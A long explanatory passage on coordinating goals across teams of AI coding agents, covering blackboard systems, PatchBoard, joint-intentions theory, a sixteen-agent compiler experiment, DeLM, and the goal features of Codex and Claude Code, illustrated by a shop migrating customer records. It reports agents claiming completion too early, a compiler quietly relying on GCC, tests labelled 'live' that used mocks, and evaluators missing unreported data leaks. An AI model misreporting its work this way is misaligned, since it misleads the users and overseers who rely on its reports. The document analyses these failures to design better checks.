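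A user can also attach small programs, called hooks, to certain events. One kind runs when an agent tries to mark a task as completed, and can block the change and send the agent an explanation. The shop could use it to compare each batch with the original records. This would catch a teammate that claims completion too early, but not one that never updates the list, because the hook would never run. To catch the second kind, the shop could use the hook that runs when a teammate is about to go idle to check for batches the agent has copied but not marked.

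The three states also leave out some of what a progress record should contain. A teammate that gives up on 1,200 malformed addresses can't mark the task as abandoned. If it leaves the task in progress, the work appears to be continuing, and if it marks the task as completed, the dependent tasks will start.

Most of the goal is stated outside the task list. Each teammate loads the project's standing instructions file and a prompt the lead wrote for it, but not the lead's conversation with the user. The list also doesn't determine when the work ends. Anthropic notes that the lead sometimes concludes the team has finished while tasks are still incomplete, and advises the user to tell it to keep going.

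### Who may change an entry

A corrupted entry in a shared workspace can mislead every agent that reads it. Hearsay-II could let any program alter any hypothesis because it was designed to allow for errors, rate its hypotheses and keep competing ones side by side. But the shop wants a single status for each batch and a single completion test for its migration, so its system needs rules about who may change which entry.

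Even agents allowed to change an entry can damage it by working from an old copy. Suppose the board shows 26,000 records as done, and two agents each finish a batch of 1,000. If both read the total before either updates it, both will write 27,000. The correct total is 28,000, but nothing on the board shows that a batch is missing. A lock prevents this if each agent holds it from the time it reads the total until it has written the new one. Another solution, similar to the rule that replaced Cursor's lock, is to have each agent state the value it read and to reject the change if that value is no longer current.

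*PatchBoard* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses this second solution in a system where no agent writes to the board directly. An agent called the Architect runs once at the start to turn the user's request into a blueprint. The blueprint defines a *schema*, which lists the fields on the board and the kind of value each can contain. It also lists the workers, the fields each may read or write, and the rules for which changes call up which worker. From then on, an ordinary program called the kernel runs the system, so PatchBoard also partly resembles designs that keep the goal in the runtime.

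The kernel gives each worker a limited view of the board, and the worker returns a proposed change, or patch. The kernel applies the patch to a temporary copy and accepts it only if five conditions hold:

$$\text{Accept} = \text{Syntax}(\Delta) \land \text{Auth}(\Delta, W) \land (\hat{S} \neq \bot) \land \text{Valid}(\hat{S}) \land \text{Inv}(S, \Delta, \hat{S})$$

Here $\Delta$ is the patch, $W$ is the set of fields that the worker may write, $S$ is the current board and $\hat{S}$ is the copy with the patch applied. The patch must have the right format, touch only permitted fields and apply successfully ($\bot$ stands for failure). It will not apply if it tests for an old value that has since changed. The resulting board must fit the schema. The last condition covers any further rules in the blueprint about which changes are allowed. If the patch fails, the kernel leaves the board as it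 was and logs the reason.

These rules can separate doing a piece of work from approving it. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, one worker may add draft claims to the board, but only a verifier may change a claim's status. Workers cannot delete entries unless the blueprint gives their role permission. The log records who made each change, which view of the board they had, and the board's state afterwards, so an auditor can replay the accepted changes without rerunning the models.

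Agent teams in Claude Code are more permissive. In sessions with a shared task list, a teammate that runs inside the lead's process always gets the tools for creating and updating tasks, even if the user's definition of its role forbids them. So the shop couldn't use that definition to create a reviewer that can read the list but not change it.

Zhang and colleagues tested PatchBoard on ALFWorld, a set of text-based simulated household tasks, with 630 attempts for each system. PatchBoard succeeded in 84.6% of attempts, compared with 61.6% for Flock, a blackboard system, and 30.8% for a supervisor-led team that the researchers built with the LangGraph toolkit. PatchBoard used 45,500 tokens per success, compared with 64,200 for Flock and 368,300 for the supervisor-led team. Differences between whole systems could have many causes, so the researchers also tested a plain blackboard and one with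 structured data on the same tasks. Both solved fewer tasks than PatchBoard, which suggests that sharing information does not fully explain its success.

Removing the limits on what each worker could see lowered success about as much as removing the patches and schema. Agents did best with the smallest view of the board that the researchers tested, whereas Han and Zhang's agents read all of it. But a limited view creates a risk for goals. When space is short, the kernel prioritises the current task, required fields and recent changes, and summarises older material. A constraint that nobody has edited recently could end up in a summary unless the blueprint makes it a required field.

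Zhang and colleagues introduced 200 faults of each of several types to see which would get onto the board. The table shows the share each system accepted.

| Fault | Plain blackboard | Structured blackboard | PatchBoard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid format | 81% | 23% | 0% |
| Wrong field or type of value | 76% | 18% | 0% |
| Change without permission | 68% | 52% | 0% |
| False claim | 70% | 66% | 43% |

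The zeros confirm that the kernel rejects the faults it was designed to reject. The last row is more informative. PatchBoard accepted 43% of false statements that a worker wrote in the right field with permission, because such statements satisfy the schema. The kernel also halted 96% of runs in which agents were stuck in a loop, compared with 39% for the structured blackboard and 12% for the plain one.

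PatchBoard depends heavily on the Architect. The kernel checks that the blueprint is well formed, with declared workers and valid fields, but it can't check whether the permissions are wise. If the Architect let every worker edit the completion test, the kernel would accept those edits. Zhang and colleagues also note that ALFWorld has clearly defined states and conditions for success, and that open-ended work such as software engineering may need richer schemas and more complex checks.

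### The shop's records on a board

Suppose the shop's manager writes the outcome, the ban on moving personal data, the deadline and the completion test on a board as four separate entries. Only the manager may edit these entries. An agent adds 40 tasks, each a batch of 1,000 records. Workers may claim a batch, update the status of their own batch and add to a list of findings. Only the comparison program may mark a batch as matched.

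By Wednesday, the new system has rejected 1,200 addresses. A copying agent posts a request for help, and an agent with the shop's postcode table volunteers. The request doesn't mention the ban, but the volunteer's view of the board includes it as a required field.

The table covers only domestic addresses, and no agent volunteers for the 90 foreign ones. In Google's system, the main agent would see that no useful answer had arrived and could try something else. The shop's board has no such agent, so it needs a rule that sends any request left unanswered for an hour to the manager. Without that rule, the hardest records could still be unfinished on Friday, because every agent is free to leave them to the others.

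The duplicates are easier to find than they were under a planner. Each worker that finds customers listed twice adds them to the findings, and a short program can count all 800 without relying on a subplanner to report the total. No worker can settle the matter by rewriting the completion test. But an entry in the findings is easy to overlook, and somebody still has to ask the manager whether to merge the records.

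When the manager decides that evening to drop the inactive customers, only one entry needs editing, and each agent will read the new version when it starts its next task. Agents in the middle of a batch still have the old version in their context windows. The shop can catch these agents with PatchBoard's test for old values. The goal gets a version number, and every worker includes that number when it reports a batch as copied. A report based on version 1 fails once the board shows version 2, and the worker has to read the goal again before it can continue. The 26,000 records already in the new system need a separate task, because the workers reported them before the change.

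The board's rules cover only what agents write on it, so they cannot stop an agent from using an outside correction service.

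## Can agents pursue a common goal with nobody in charge?

Most blackboard systems kept a scheduler or a main agent that decided what happened next. Some designers remove that too, giving every agent the whole goal and leaving the agents to divide the work, share what they learn and judge when to stop. In the 1990s, researchers worked out what a group of agents would need to do this. Two projects from 2026, a compiler written by sixteen agents and a Stanford University system called DeLM, meet some of those needs and use tests and shared records to avoid others.

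### What makes a goal joint

*Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) begins by distinguishing a convoy from ordinary traffic, in which drivers act at the same time and follow the same signs without being a team. Drivers who agree to travel in convoy are a team because they share certain beliefs and goals about the trip.

It is not enough for each driver in a convoy to intend to do their part. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, imagine driver A leading driver B until B knows the way home. Both intend this, and each knows that the other does. If A realises that he doesn't know where B lives, he has to give up the intention, and nothing in the agreement stops him from speeding away. The convoy can also break up because one driver wrongly thinks the other has a reason to leave it. If B pulls over with engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way, and drive on.

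The remedy is a *joint persistent goal*. Tambe, in *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, restates the definition in three clauses. A team has a joint persistent goal to bring about an outcome, $p$, if:

1. All members mutually believe that $p$ is not yet true.
2. All members mutually know that they want $p$ to become true.
3. Until they mutually believe that $p$ has been achieved, is impossible or has become irrelevant, they mutually believe that each of them holds $p$ as a *weak goal*.

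An agent can hold a weak goal in two ways. Either it believes that $p$ is not yet true and wants it to be, or it has privately discovered that $p$ is achieved, impossible or irrelevant and is committed to making this known to the whole team. In slightly simplified notation, the definition for two agents is:

$$\text{JPG}(p,q) = \text{MB}(\neg p) \land \text{MG}(p) \land \text{UNTIL}\big[\text{MB}(p) \lor \text{MB}(\Box\neg p) \lor \text{MB}(\neg q)\big]\;\text{WMG}(p)$$

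MB stands for mutual belief, MG for a mutual goal and WMG for the mutual belief that both agents hold the weak goal. The expression $\Box\neg p$ means that $p$ will never be true. The condition $q$ is the reason for pursuing $p$, and the team may drop $p$ once the agents mutually believe that $q$ is false.

The definition fails without the weak goal. If the members had to keep wanting $p$ until they all knew its outcome, an agent that privately learned that $p$ was impossible would violate the definition before it could tell anyone, because it could not go on wanting $p$. Letting members quit as soon as doubt arises would not work either, because any uncertainty about a colleague would then dissolve the team.

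Levesque and colleagues instead have the agent stop working towards $p$ and commit to informing the others. They prove that this commitment lasts until the team knows. They also prove that a joint goal commits each member individually, so no agent may quit merely because it suspects that another has. An agent can reasonably carry on because its partners are committed to telling it if the work has become futile.

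Tambe had seen teams fail without such a duty. In military training simulations in 1995 and 1996, software agents flew helicopters using coordination rules that programmers had written case by case. One company of helicopters waited indefinitely for a report from a scout that had crashed into a hillside. In another run, only the scout survived, and it surveyed the battle position and then waited for the others. A commander broke off an engagement and flew home without the rest of the company.

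Programmers could add a rule for each failure, but new failures kept appearing. Tambe instead built STEAM, a set of about 300 general rules based on joint goals. Under these rules, the commander would have had to tell the company that the engagement was over. A team using STEAM adopts a joint goal only after one agent sends a request and all the others confirm.

But a crashed scout can't report that it has crashed. Levesque and colleagues assume for simplicity that agents can always reach the correct mutual belief. STEAM partly addresses this problem by having team members monitor each other and reassign a role when its holder fails.

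### The shop's records as a joint goal

For an agent built on a language model, the closest thing to a belief is text in its context window, and the closest thing to a goal is an instruction it acts on. Suppose four such agents jointly take on the shop's migration. Let $p$ be the statement that by Friday every record in the new system matches its original and no personal data has left the company's servers. Let $q$ be the statement that the manager still wants the migration.

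On Wednesday evening, all four agents have the goal and the count of 26,000 finished records in their context windows, and each has confirmed to the others that it is working on the job. If the agent running the final comparison later finds that everything matches, it has to tell the other three so that they can stop. If the manager cancels the migration and tells only one agent, that agent must tell the others. This duty to share news would help keep the agents' context windows from holding different versions of the goal.

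The wording of $p$ determines what else the agents must report. Since $p$ includes the constraint, a single leak of personal data makes it permanently false, and any agent that notices the leak must tell the team. If the shop had defined $p$ as matching records alone, an agent that saw another send addresses to an outside service would have no duty under the definition to report it.

The definition works less well for partial failure. Suppose one agent finds that nobody can repair the 90 foreign addresses by Friday. Then $p$ is impossible, and once all four agents know this, their joint goal ends, even though they could still move the other 39,910 records. The sensible response is to agree on a smaller goal, but the definition doesn't specify who may propose one or whether the manager must approve it. It does rule out switching to another goal, such as merging the 800 duplicates, without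 telling anyone.

Mutual belief is also hard to achieve, because all the agents must believe something, believe that the others believe it, believe that the others believe that everyone believes it, and so on without end. *Hybrid BDI-POMDP Framework for Multiagent Teaming* (2011) notes that infinitely nested beliefs are difficult to achieve in practice. If one of the shop's agents sends a message, it needs an acknowledgement to know that the message arrived, the recipient needs another to know that the acknowledgement arrived, and the exchange has no natural end.

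*Joint Behavior and Common Belief* (Friedenberg, 2023) shows that agents can act together under a weaker condition than common belief, which Friedenberg calls *action-stamped* common belief. If one agent acts after another, the earlier agent does not need to believe that the later one already knows the plan. The later agent only needs the right beliefs when it carries out its own part. In the shop, an agent that copies a batch and logs it does not need to know whether the comparing agent has read the entry yet. The comparing agent only has to read it before it starts comparing. A shared log can therefore support joint work without an endless exchange of confirmations.

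The overhead of telling every agent everything can also outweigh the benefit. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011) notes that joint intentions theory comes with no claim of optimality. In an earlier system by Jennings, agents announced success as soon as they believed they had achieved the goal. Agents in STEAM instead weigh the overhead of a message against the risk of poor coordination.

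### Plans that no agent knows in full

Agents with a joint goal still need a way to divide the work. Grosz and Kraus (1996) address this with *SharedPlans* in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*. In their main example, Kate and Dan agree to make dinner. Kate will make the appetizer, Dan will make lasagna, and they will make the dessert together. They have to agree on this overall recipe and work out the details of the dessert together, but Kate doesn't need to know how Dan makes his lasagna.

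Grosz and Kraus distinguish between intending *to* do something and intending *that* something happen. If Kate is making the appetizer, Dan can't intend to make it, but he can intend that she be able to. This gives him a reason not to take the only pan when she needs it, and to tell her if he notices a conflict. Each agent in a SharedPlan intends that the group do the whole task and that its partners be able to do their parts.

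The plan can be partial at every level. Kate may have decided to make mushroom puffs without choosing a recipe, and if her attempt fails, the group's plan becomes less complete and needs revising. This account describes long jobs better than a definition that treats the goal as a single proposition. The shop's agents could agree to copy, repair and compare the records before any of them knows how to repair a foreign address.

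SharedPlans have looser rules about communication. An agent that can't finish its part will normally tell the others, because it still intends that the group succeed and telling them will help. But an agent that gives up on the group's task altogether may leave without explaining why, unless one of its other intentions gives it a reason to. Grosz and Kraus present this as flexibility. The shop would probably prefer the stricter rule, since an agent that silently abandons a batch leaves a gap that the others won't find until the final comparison.

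Both theories need some way for the group to choose a plan and assign tasks. Grosz and Kraus require the agents to have agreed on procedures for this but do not specify the procedures. Jennings turned the theory of joint intentions into a working system for managing electricity transport, one of the first practical versions of a theory of teamwork. Grosz and Kraus observe that in this system a single agent, the central organiser, chose the recipe and assigned the tasks.

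In 1980, Reid Smith published a way to assign tasks without a permanent organiser. In Smith's *Contract Net*, an agent with a task to assign broadcasts an announcement that describes the task and states which agents are eligible, what a bid should contain and when bidding closes. Agents that could do the work send bids, and the announcer awards the task to the best bidder. The winner can split the task and announce the parts in turn, so the same agent can be the manager of one contract and the contractor on another.

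The shop could use the Contract Net for its 1,200 malformed addresses. One agent announces the job and the agent with the postcode table bids for it, so nobody has to know beforehand which agent has the table. This decentralises the assignment of work, but it doesn't give every agent the goal. The winning bidder needs to know only what is in its contract, and the overall goal can remain with the agent that made the first announcement. If that agent leaves a constraint out of the contract, the contractor won't know about it, just as when a planner leaves one out of a brief.

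### Sixteen agents and a set of tests

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described an experiment with no planner. He had sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. The compiler had to be able to compile the kernel of the Linux operating system.

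Each agent ran in an endless loop that began each session with a prompt. The prompt described the problem and told the agent to break the work into small pieces, track what it was doing, decide what to do next and keep going until the result was perfect. The agent copied the shared code, worked on it, merged in the other agents' changes and uploaded the result. The loop then started another session with an empty context window. Over two weeks, the agents ran nearly 2,000 sessions, cost just under $20,000 and wrote 100,000 lines of code.

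An agent claimed a task by writing a small text file, which acted as a lock, to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git, the software that stored the code, forced the second agent to choose a different one. The agents also kept notes on their progress in the shared files, but Carlini built no other way for them to communicate and enforced no process for managing high-level goals. An agent usually took what Carlini calls the "next most obvious" problem.

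In practice, the tests became the agents' working goal. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment, because agents with a faulty test would solve the wrong problem. Late in the project, the agents began breaking existing features whenever they added new ones, so Carlini added stricter automatic checks on every change. The agents also used the tests to divide the work. While hundreds of tests were failing independently, each agent could pick a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to get a different open-source program to compile.

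This stopped working when the agents reached the Linux kernel, which was effectively one enormous test. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and then overwrote the others' fixes. The locks could keep agents on separate tasks only when there was more than one task, so sixteen agents achieved no more than one agent would have.

Carlini split the kernel's files between two compilers. A new test harness compiled most of the files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug was not in the files that the agents' compiler had handled. If it failed, the harness could recompile some of those files with GCC to narrow down the cause. This let different agents find different bugs in different files. Later, the agents also had to look for pairs of files that worked separately but failed together.

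The finished compiler could build Linux for three types of processor, along with large programs such as the database PostgreSQL. But Carlini had made several decisions that a planner might otherwise have made. Carlini wrote the tests, divided the kernel and gave some agents standing roles, such as removing duplicate code, speeding up the compiler or writing documentation. The agents had no leader among them, but they worked in an environment that Carlini kept redesigning. That may help explain why they did better than Cursor's equal agents, which avoided the hard parts of their browser, though the two projects differed in many other ways.

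The result also fell short of Carlini's request for a compiler written from scratch with no dependencies. One early stage of starting Linux on x86 processors needs 16-bit code that fits within 32 kilobytes, and the agents' compiler produced more than 60. It therefore calls GCC for that stage, which Carlini describes as cheating. A test that checks only whether Linux starts correctly would still pass.

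No agent could declare the whole project complete, because the loop always started another session. One agent ended its own loop by accidentally killing the program running it.

### How DeLM divides the work

Mao, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context*, give the agents more ways to coordinate. Their system, DeLM, short for Decentralized Language Models, runs several copies of an existing coding agent such as Codex or Claude Code. It replaces the main agent with a log and a task queue, and works as follows:

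1. Every agent receives the original task and works in its own copy of the files.
2. The first agent reserves part of the work for itself and adds other parts to the queue, or explains what prevents it from splitting the work. If it stops before doing so, the next agent takes over. After that, any agent may add tasks.
3. Each agent claims one task at a time. The first claim wins, and the others can see who made it.
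4. When an agent has a usable result, it adds a short entry to the log. A FACT entry records a finding, a FAIL entry records an approach or hypothesis that proved wrong, and a completion summary records a finished task. Entries can include files for other agents to copy.
5. Agents read new entries before they start on a new part of the problem and before they submit.
6. Each agent checks its own complete solution against the original task, deals with any relevant failures in the log and submits, even if the others are still working.

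Agents can add entries to the log but cannot edit or delete them. An agent that finds a mistake in another's work adds a FAIL entry, which stays open until somebody addresses it. The agents' instructions also make the original task authoritative, so entries in the queue divide the work but may not replace or weaken what the user asked for.

Two of four agents designing an optical device began adjusting the same five measurements. One saw the other's entry, stopped its own search and returned to a different part of the design. Carlini needed a new test harness to separate agents all working on the same problem, but these two separated on their own partway through the task.

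DeLM also addresses the problem of the helicopters that waited for a dead scout. Ordinary software tracks whether each agent is starting, is running or has ended, and every agent can see these statuses. An agent may wait only for a specific result it needs from an agent that has not ended, and for no more than 25 seconds before checking the log again. If an agent ends before finishing its task, another agent that needs the result produces it instead.

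The log can also preserve a warning that a main agent might play down. Mao and colleagues compared DeLM with AOrchestra, a research system in which an orchestrator creates workers as needed. On one task, an AOrchestra worker correctly found that combining several search filters would give wrong results. The orchestrator treated this as a trade-off, and the run failed. One of DeLM's agents found the same problem and logged it as a failure, and another agent used the entry to write a version that avoided it.

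### Accuracy, time and cost

Mao and colleagues tested DeLM on ten tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, which are done in a computer's command line, and ten from DeepSWE v1.1, which require changes to large programs. The table gives averages over three runs. The first four rows show results with the model GPT-6-Astra, and the last four with Claude Opus 5.5. Cost is the total for all the agents in a run.

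| System | Terminal-Bench accuracy | Minutes | Cost | DeepSWE accuracy | Minutes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 71.7% | 26.9 | $9.01 | 88.3% | 16.6 | $9.40 |
| Codex with subagents | 71.7% | 20.0 | $25.80 | 90.0% | 15.8 | $24.97 |
| DeLM, two agents | 85.0% | 17.5 | $13.65 | 98.3% | 13.3 | $16.83 |
| DeLM, four agents | 81.7% | 13.2 | $23.90 | 90.0% | 12.4 | $30.87 |
| Claude Code | 81.7% | 130.8 | $20.31 | 71.7% | 49.6 | $12.01 |
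| Claude Code with subagents | 80.0% | 138.6 | $30.88 | 50.0% | 57.5 | $19.83 |
| DeLM, two agents | 93.3% | 64.8 | $17.91 | 88.3% | 33.0 | $12.15 |
| DeLM, four agents | 89.2% | 52.5 | $29.98 | 90.8% | 31.6 | $24.49 |

With two agents, DeLM was faster and more accurate than a single agent in all four comparisons. It cost more with GPT-6-Astra, and about the same or less with Claude Opus 5.5. It was cheaper than either product with subagents, where a main agent delegates work and waits for results. On a single Terminal-Bench task with four agents, Claude Code's agents spent 44% of their combined time waiting, compared with 2% for DeLM's, and DeLM finished 5.5 times faster.

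Using four agents instead of two saved more time but lowered accuracy on Terminal-Bench by 3 to 4 points. Mao and colleagues explain that each agent builds less of its own solution and takes more from the others, so the parts may not fit together and one defect can spread to several submissions. On DeepSWE, four agents scored 8.3 points lower than two when both teams used GPT-6-Astra, but 2.5 points higher when both used Claude Opus 5.5. With ten tasks and three runs, differences of a few points are hard to distinguish from chance. Even DeLM's 13-point lead over Codex on Terminal-Bench was about as large as the standard deviation of DeLM's score across runs.

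Mao and colleagues picked tasks on which Codex with GPT-6-Astra took a long time, between 15 minutes and an hour on Terminal-Bench and at least 10 minutes on DeepSWE. Long tasks give agents time to benefit from sharing, so the results may not apply to short ones. The selection may also make DeLM look slightly faster relative to Codex than it is, since Codex may have been unusually slow on some of these tasks by chance. A time limit partly explains Claude Code's poor DeepSWE score with subagents. In some failed runs, the main agent reached the limit while still waiting, which cut off its subagents.

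The researchers tested which parts of DeLM mattered by removing them one at a time from the two-agent version on Terminal-Bench. The complete version ran 1.54 times as fast as a single agent when using GPT-6-Astra and 2.02 times as fast when using Claude Opus 5.5.

| Change | Speed with GPT-6-Astra | Speed with Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents share results only after finishing a task | 0.98 times | 0.93 times |
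| Agents can't see what the others are working on | 0.87 times | 0.82 times |
| Direct messages replace the shared log | 1.09 times | 1.03 times |

Each change removed nearly all of the speed advantage, or more than all of it, so two agents without the full set of mechanisms were about as fast as one. The changes affected accuracy much less, with a largest drop of 3.3 points, compared with DeLM's leads of 13.3 and 11.7 points over the single agents. DeLM's agents also receive several pages of instructions, mostly about using the log and queue but partly about checking their work against the original task. The versions with subagents received one extra sentence, which asked them to use subagents. The longer instructions could account for some of the accuracy that Mao and colleagues attribute to coordination.

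DeLM's log is also poorly suited to counting. On OOLONG, which tests classifying and counting many entries, DeLM scored 53.3%, compared with 56.0% for a method in which the model writes code to process the data. Combining the two methods scored 64.0%.

### Records in place of beliefs

Both projects show every agent the same goal and rely on a shared record for most of the remaining coordination. Neither tries to create mutual belief. The table compares them with what a joint goal requires.

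| Requirement | Compiler project | DeLM |
|---|---|---|
| All agents pursue the same outcome | Every session starts from a prompt with the goal | Every agent receives the original task |
| Agents know that the others are pursuing it | Lock files show current tasks | Agents see each other's claims and status |
| An agent reports success | It uploads code that passes the tests | It publishes a summary and files |
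| An agent reports that the goal is impossible | Agents often list failed approaches | Agents must log relevant failures |
| An agent reports that the goal is irrelevant | No set procedure | No set procedure |

Agents in both systems can report progress more easily than they can report that the work should stop. Neither system has a standard way to record that a goal is impossible, as opposed to recording that one approach failed. DeLM's agents are not allowed to finish while they know of an unresolved failure in something the task requires. If one of the shop's agents established that the foreign addresses were beyond repair, it could keep trying until its time ran out.

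The agents in DeLM also share a goal less than it first appears. Each agent assembles a complete solution and can submit it without the others, so an agent that leaves without telling the others does less harm than it would in a convoy. The user then has to choose between two or four answers. This suits software, which is easy to copy. To work the same way, the shop would need four complete copies of its customers' personal data. Otherwise, its agents would have to share one database and accept the problems of depending on each other.

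The two systems respond differently when the user changes the goal. Carlini's loop rereads the prompt from a file at the start of every session, so editing that file would give each agent the new goal at its next session. DeLM's agents keep the same session throughout, and its algorithm treats the task as a fixed input. If the shop's manager decided on Wednesday to drop the inactive customers and posted this in the log, the agents would have reason to disregard it, because their instructions rank the original task above anything posted there.

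## Can the goal be kept outside the agents?

When a user changes a goal midway, the new version has to reach agents that are still working from the old one. In spring 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released features that store the goal as a record in the runtime, where compaction can't delete it and the user can change it directly. OpenAI released its feature on 30 April in the command-line version of Codex. Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, writes that Codex keeps looping until it judges that it has met the goal or has used up its token budget. Anthropic added a similar command to Claude Code two weeks later, according to its *Week 20 · May 11–15, 2026* (2026). The Japanese technology site gihyo.jp (2026) reported that OpenAI's feature left its experimental stage on 21 May.

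### The record in Codex

Codex attaches each goal to a *thread*, a single session that contains the user's prompts, the model's output and the tool calls. According to *OpenAI Codex /goal 源码级剖析*, a source-code analysis by the blogger 60ke, the goal's record contains the objective (up to 4,000 characters), a status, an optional token budget, the tokens and time used so far, and the times it was created and last changed. The runtime keeps the record in a database, so it survives compaction and restarts.

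The user's whole request, including the outcome, constraints, deadline and completion test, goes into a single objective field as ordinary prose. The runtime can count tokens against the budget, but it can't check the request itself because it is written as prose.

The wording of that prose therefore matters a good deal. gu-log's *OpenAI's Codex Goals Guide* (2026), a summary of OpenAI's own guide, recommends that a goal cover not only the outcome, the evidence and the constraints but also the files and tools the agent may use, a way of choosing the next step, and the circumstances in which the agent should stop and report that it is stuck. The shop's manager might write:

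> Move all 40,000 customer records to the new system by Friday, verified by the comparison program. No personal data may leave the company's servers. Use only the two databases and the postcode table. After each batch, log the mismatches and repair the most common fault first. If no permitted way to repair a record remains, stop and list what you tried.

The record's status can be active, paused, blocked, complete, budget-limited or usage-limited. "Usage-limited" refers to usage limits other than the goal's own budget. The table shows who can make each status change, according to two readings of the code, 60ke's and Shi's *Codex Source Dive (II)*.

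| Change | Who can make it |
|---|---|
| Create a goal | The user, or the model at the user's request if the thread has no goal |
| Edit or clear the goal | The user |
| Pause or resume it | The user, and the runtime when the user interrupts a turn |
| Mark it complete or blocked | The model |
| Mark it budget-limited or usage-limited | The runtime |

A model that can't rewrite the objective may still have written it. Trail of Bits' *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026) recommends having Codex set its own goals, and the security firm's engineers rarely type the `/goal` command themselves. This saves effort, but the runtime then preserves the model's version of the request, along with any omissions. The shop's manager should read that version before the work starts.

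OpenAI has adjusted these rules since the launch. *Codex /goal Implementation* (erbanku, 2026) describes the April code, which had no blocked state, so a stuck model could not record that it was stuck. In that version, reopening a thread also reactivated a paused goal. If the manager had paused the migration to think about the 800 duplicates, then reopened the thread to ask a question, the agents could have resumed before the manager had decided anything. According to *Goal Mode* (Vaughan, 2026), since version 0.133.0 a paused goal stays paused unless the user chooses to resume it.

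### Starting another turn

A *turn* begins when the model receives input and ends when it hands back control. Codex normally then waits for the user. If the thread has a goal, the runtime can start the next turn itself, but only if all of these conditions hold:

- The goal is active and within its budget.
- The thread is idle and no message from the user is waiting.
- Codex is not in Plan mode, in which it proposes work without carrying it out.
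- The previous automatic turn included a tool call.

The last condition prevents a model from spending the budget on announcements that it is about to continue.

At the start of each automatic turn, the runtime adds a hidden message to the model's input. The message, as 60ke reproduces it, restates the objective, gives the remaining budget and tells the model not to redefine success around an easier task. Before marking the goal complete, the model must work out the specific requirements and check them against the current state of the work. This audit must "prove completion, not merely fail to find obvious remaining work". The model may mark the goal blocked only when the same obstacle has persisted for at least three goal turns in a row.

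These rules address known faults, such as declaring success too early, but the model may follow them badly. The budget relies less on the model following instructions. When the token count reaches the limit, the runtime marks the goal budget-limited and prompts the model to summarise its progress and wrap up. If that happened with 39,000 of the shop's records moved, the manager would see that the goal had run out of budget, not that Codex had completed it.

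When the user edits the objective, the runtime also sends the model a message that the new text replaces the old, with an instruction to avoid work that served only the old version. DeLM lacked this. The manager who decides on Wednesday to drop the inactive customers can edit the goal, and Codex then has an explicit instruction to stop copying them.

The manager still has to put the change in the right place. OpenAI's *Prompting* notes that users can also adjust constraints by sending follow-up messages. Codex may later compact the conversation containing those messages, so a constraint that has to last is safer in the goal itself. The record also covers only one thread, so if the shop splits its migration across four threads, the manager has four goals to edit.

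### A second model as judge

Claude Code takes the decision about completion away from the working agent. The user sets a condition, such as "the comparison program reports 40,000 matches", and Claude starts work with that condition as its instruction. As Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* explains, the runtime sends the condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model after each turn. This evaluator returns one of three verdicts, with a short reason:

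- **Not yet met:** Claude starts another turn and uses the reason as guidance.
- **Met:** The runtime clears the goal and records it as achieved.
- **Impossible:** The runtime clears the goal and records it as failed.

The third verdict gives Claude Code a standard way to record that a goal is out of reach, which neither the compiler project nor DeLM had. It also gives considerable power to the evaluator, which is a small model. If Claude writes that the 90 foreign addresses are beyond repair, the evaluator could reasonably conclude that the program will never report 40,000 matches and end the run, even if thousands of ordinary records were still unprocessed.

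The evaluator can't run commands or open files, so it judges only what Claude has put in the conversation. Anthropic advises users to write conditions that Claude's output can demonstrate, such as a test result. The evaluator's limited view matters more when Claude delegates. If a subagent sends addresses to an outside service and doesn't mention it in its summary, the evaluator has no evidence of the breach.

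If subagents are still working in the background when a turn ends, the runtime postpones the verdict. After 30 minutes, it lists the running tasks and prompts Claude to read their output and to fix or stop any that are stuck. It repeats these check-ins at longer intervals.

A Claude Code goal is less durable than a Codex one. Claude Code restores an active goal when the user reopens the session, but resets the counts of turns, time and tokens. It clears the goal after certain errors that the user has to fix, such as running out of credit or a context window that is still over its limit after compaction. If the shop's credit runs out on Wednesday night, the manager has to add credit and then set the goal again. Claude Code's limits on the length of a run are also looser. A user can add "or stop after 20 turns" to the condition, but the evaluator judges this from Claude's progress reports,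 whereas the Codex runtime counts tokens itself.

### Three ways to judge the shop's migration

The shop could have the working agent, a second model, or a program decide when the migration is complete. Neither company's guide reports how often its judge is wrong, so the comparison is based on what each judge can examine.

| Judge | What it examines | How unfinished work could pass |
|---|---|---|
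| The working agent | Anything it chooses to check | It counts 40,000 rows in the new system and assumes that their contents match |
| A second model without tools | The condition and the conversation | The agent reports no mismatches after a comparison that skipped the blocked records |
| A program | The two databases | It checks every record in the new system but never looks for missing ones |

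Codex stops when it is "confident it has reached the stopping condition", according to OpenAI's *Follow a goal*. It makes that judgment in the same context as the work, so a mistake about what counts as a match can affect both. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Codex Desktop repeatedly loses the original acceptance goal after compaction*, a user complains that Codex described components as complete without running the live acceptance test, and that some tests it labelled "live" used only mocks, which are stand-ins for real services. This is one person's account, but the shop could easily have the same problem if an agent tested its copying script on a mock database and never compared the real ones.

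A second model acting as evaluator would catch an agent that stopped while openly listing 1,200 records as blocked. It is much less likely to catch a careless check. Suppose Claude writes and runs a comparison script that skips blocked records, and the script prints "no mismatches". The output is accurate for the records the script examined, but the evaluator can't count the rows itself to see whether any were skipped. The evaluator that Anthropic used when building whole applications could have investigated, because it had tools for operating the finished program.

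A program can count the rows, but it checks only what its author thought of. The shop's comparison might take each record in the new system and look for its original in the old one. If the agents copied 38,800 records perfectly but left out the 1,200 with malformed addresses, that check would pass. Looking for a copy of each old record in the new system would reveal the omission but miss any extra records the agents had created by mistake, so the shop needs both checks. Neither would detect that personal data had left the servers.

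Trail of Bits used a two-sided test of this kind. Its engineers had Codex turn each project's past security flaws into rules for Semgrep, a tool that searches code for patterns. Every rule had to flag the vulnerable version of the code but not the repaired one, so a rule that flagged everything or nothing would fail. Codex then used the rules to flag 11 possible variants of those flaws across several projects.

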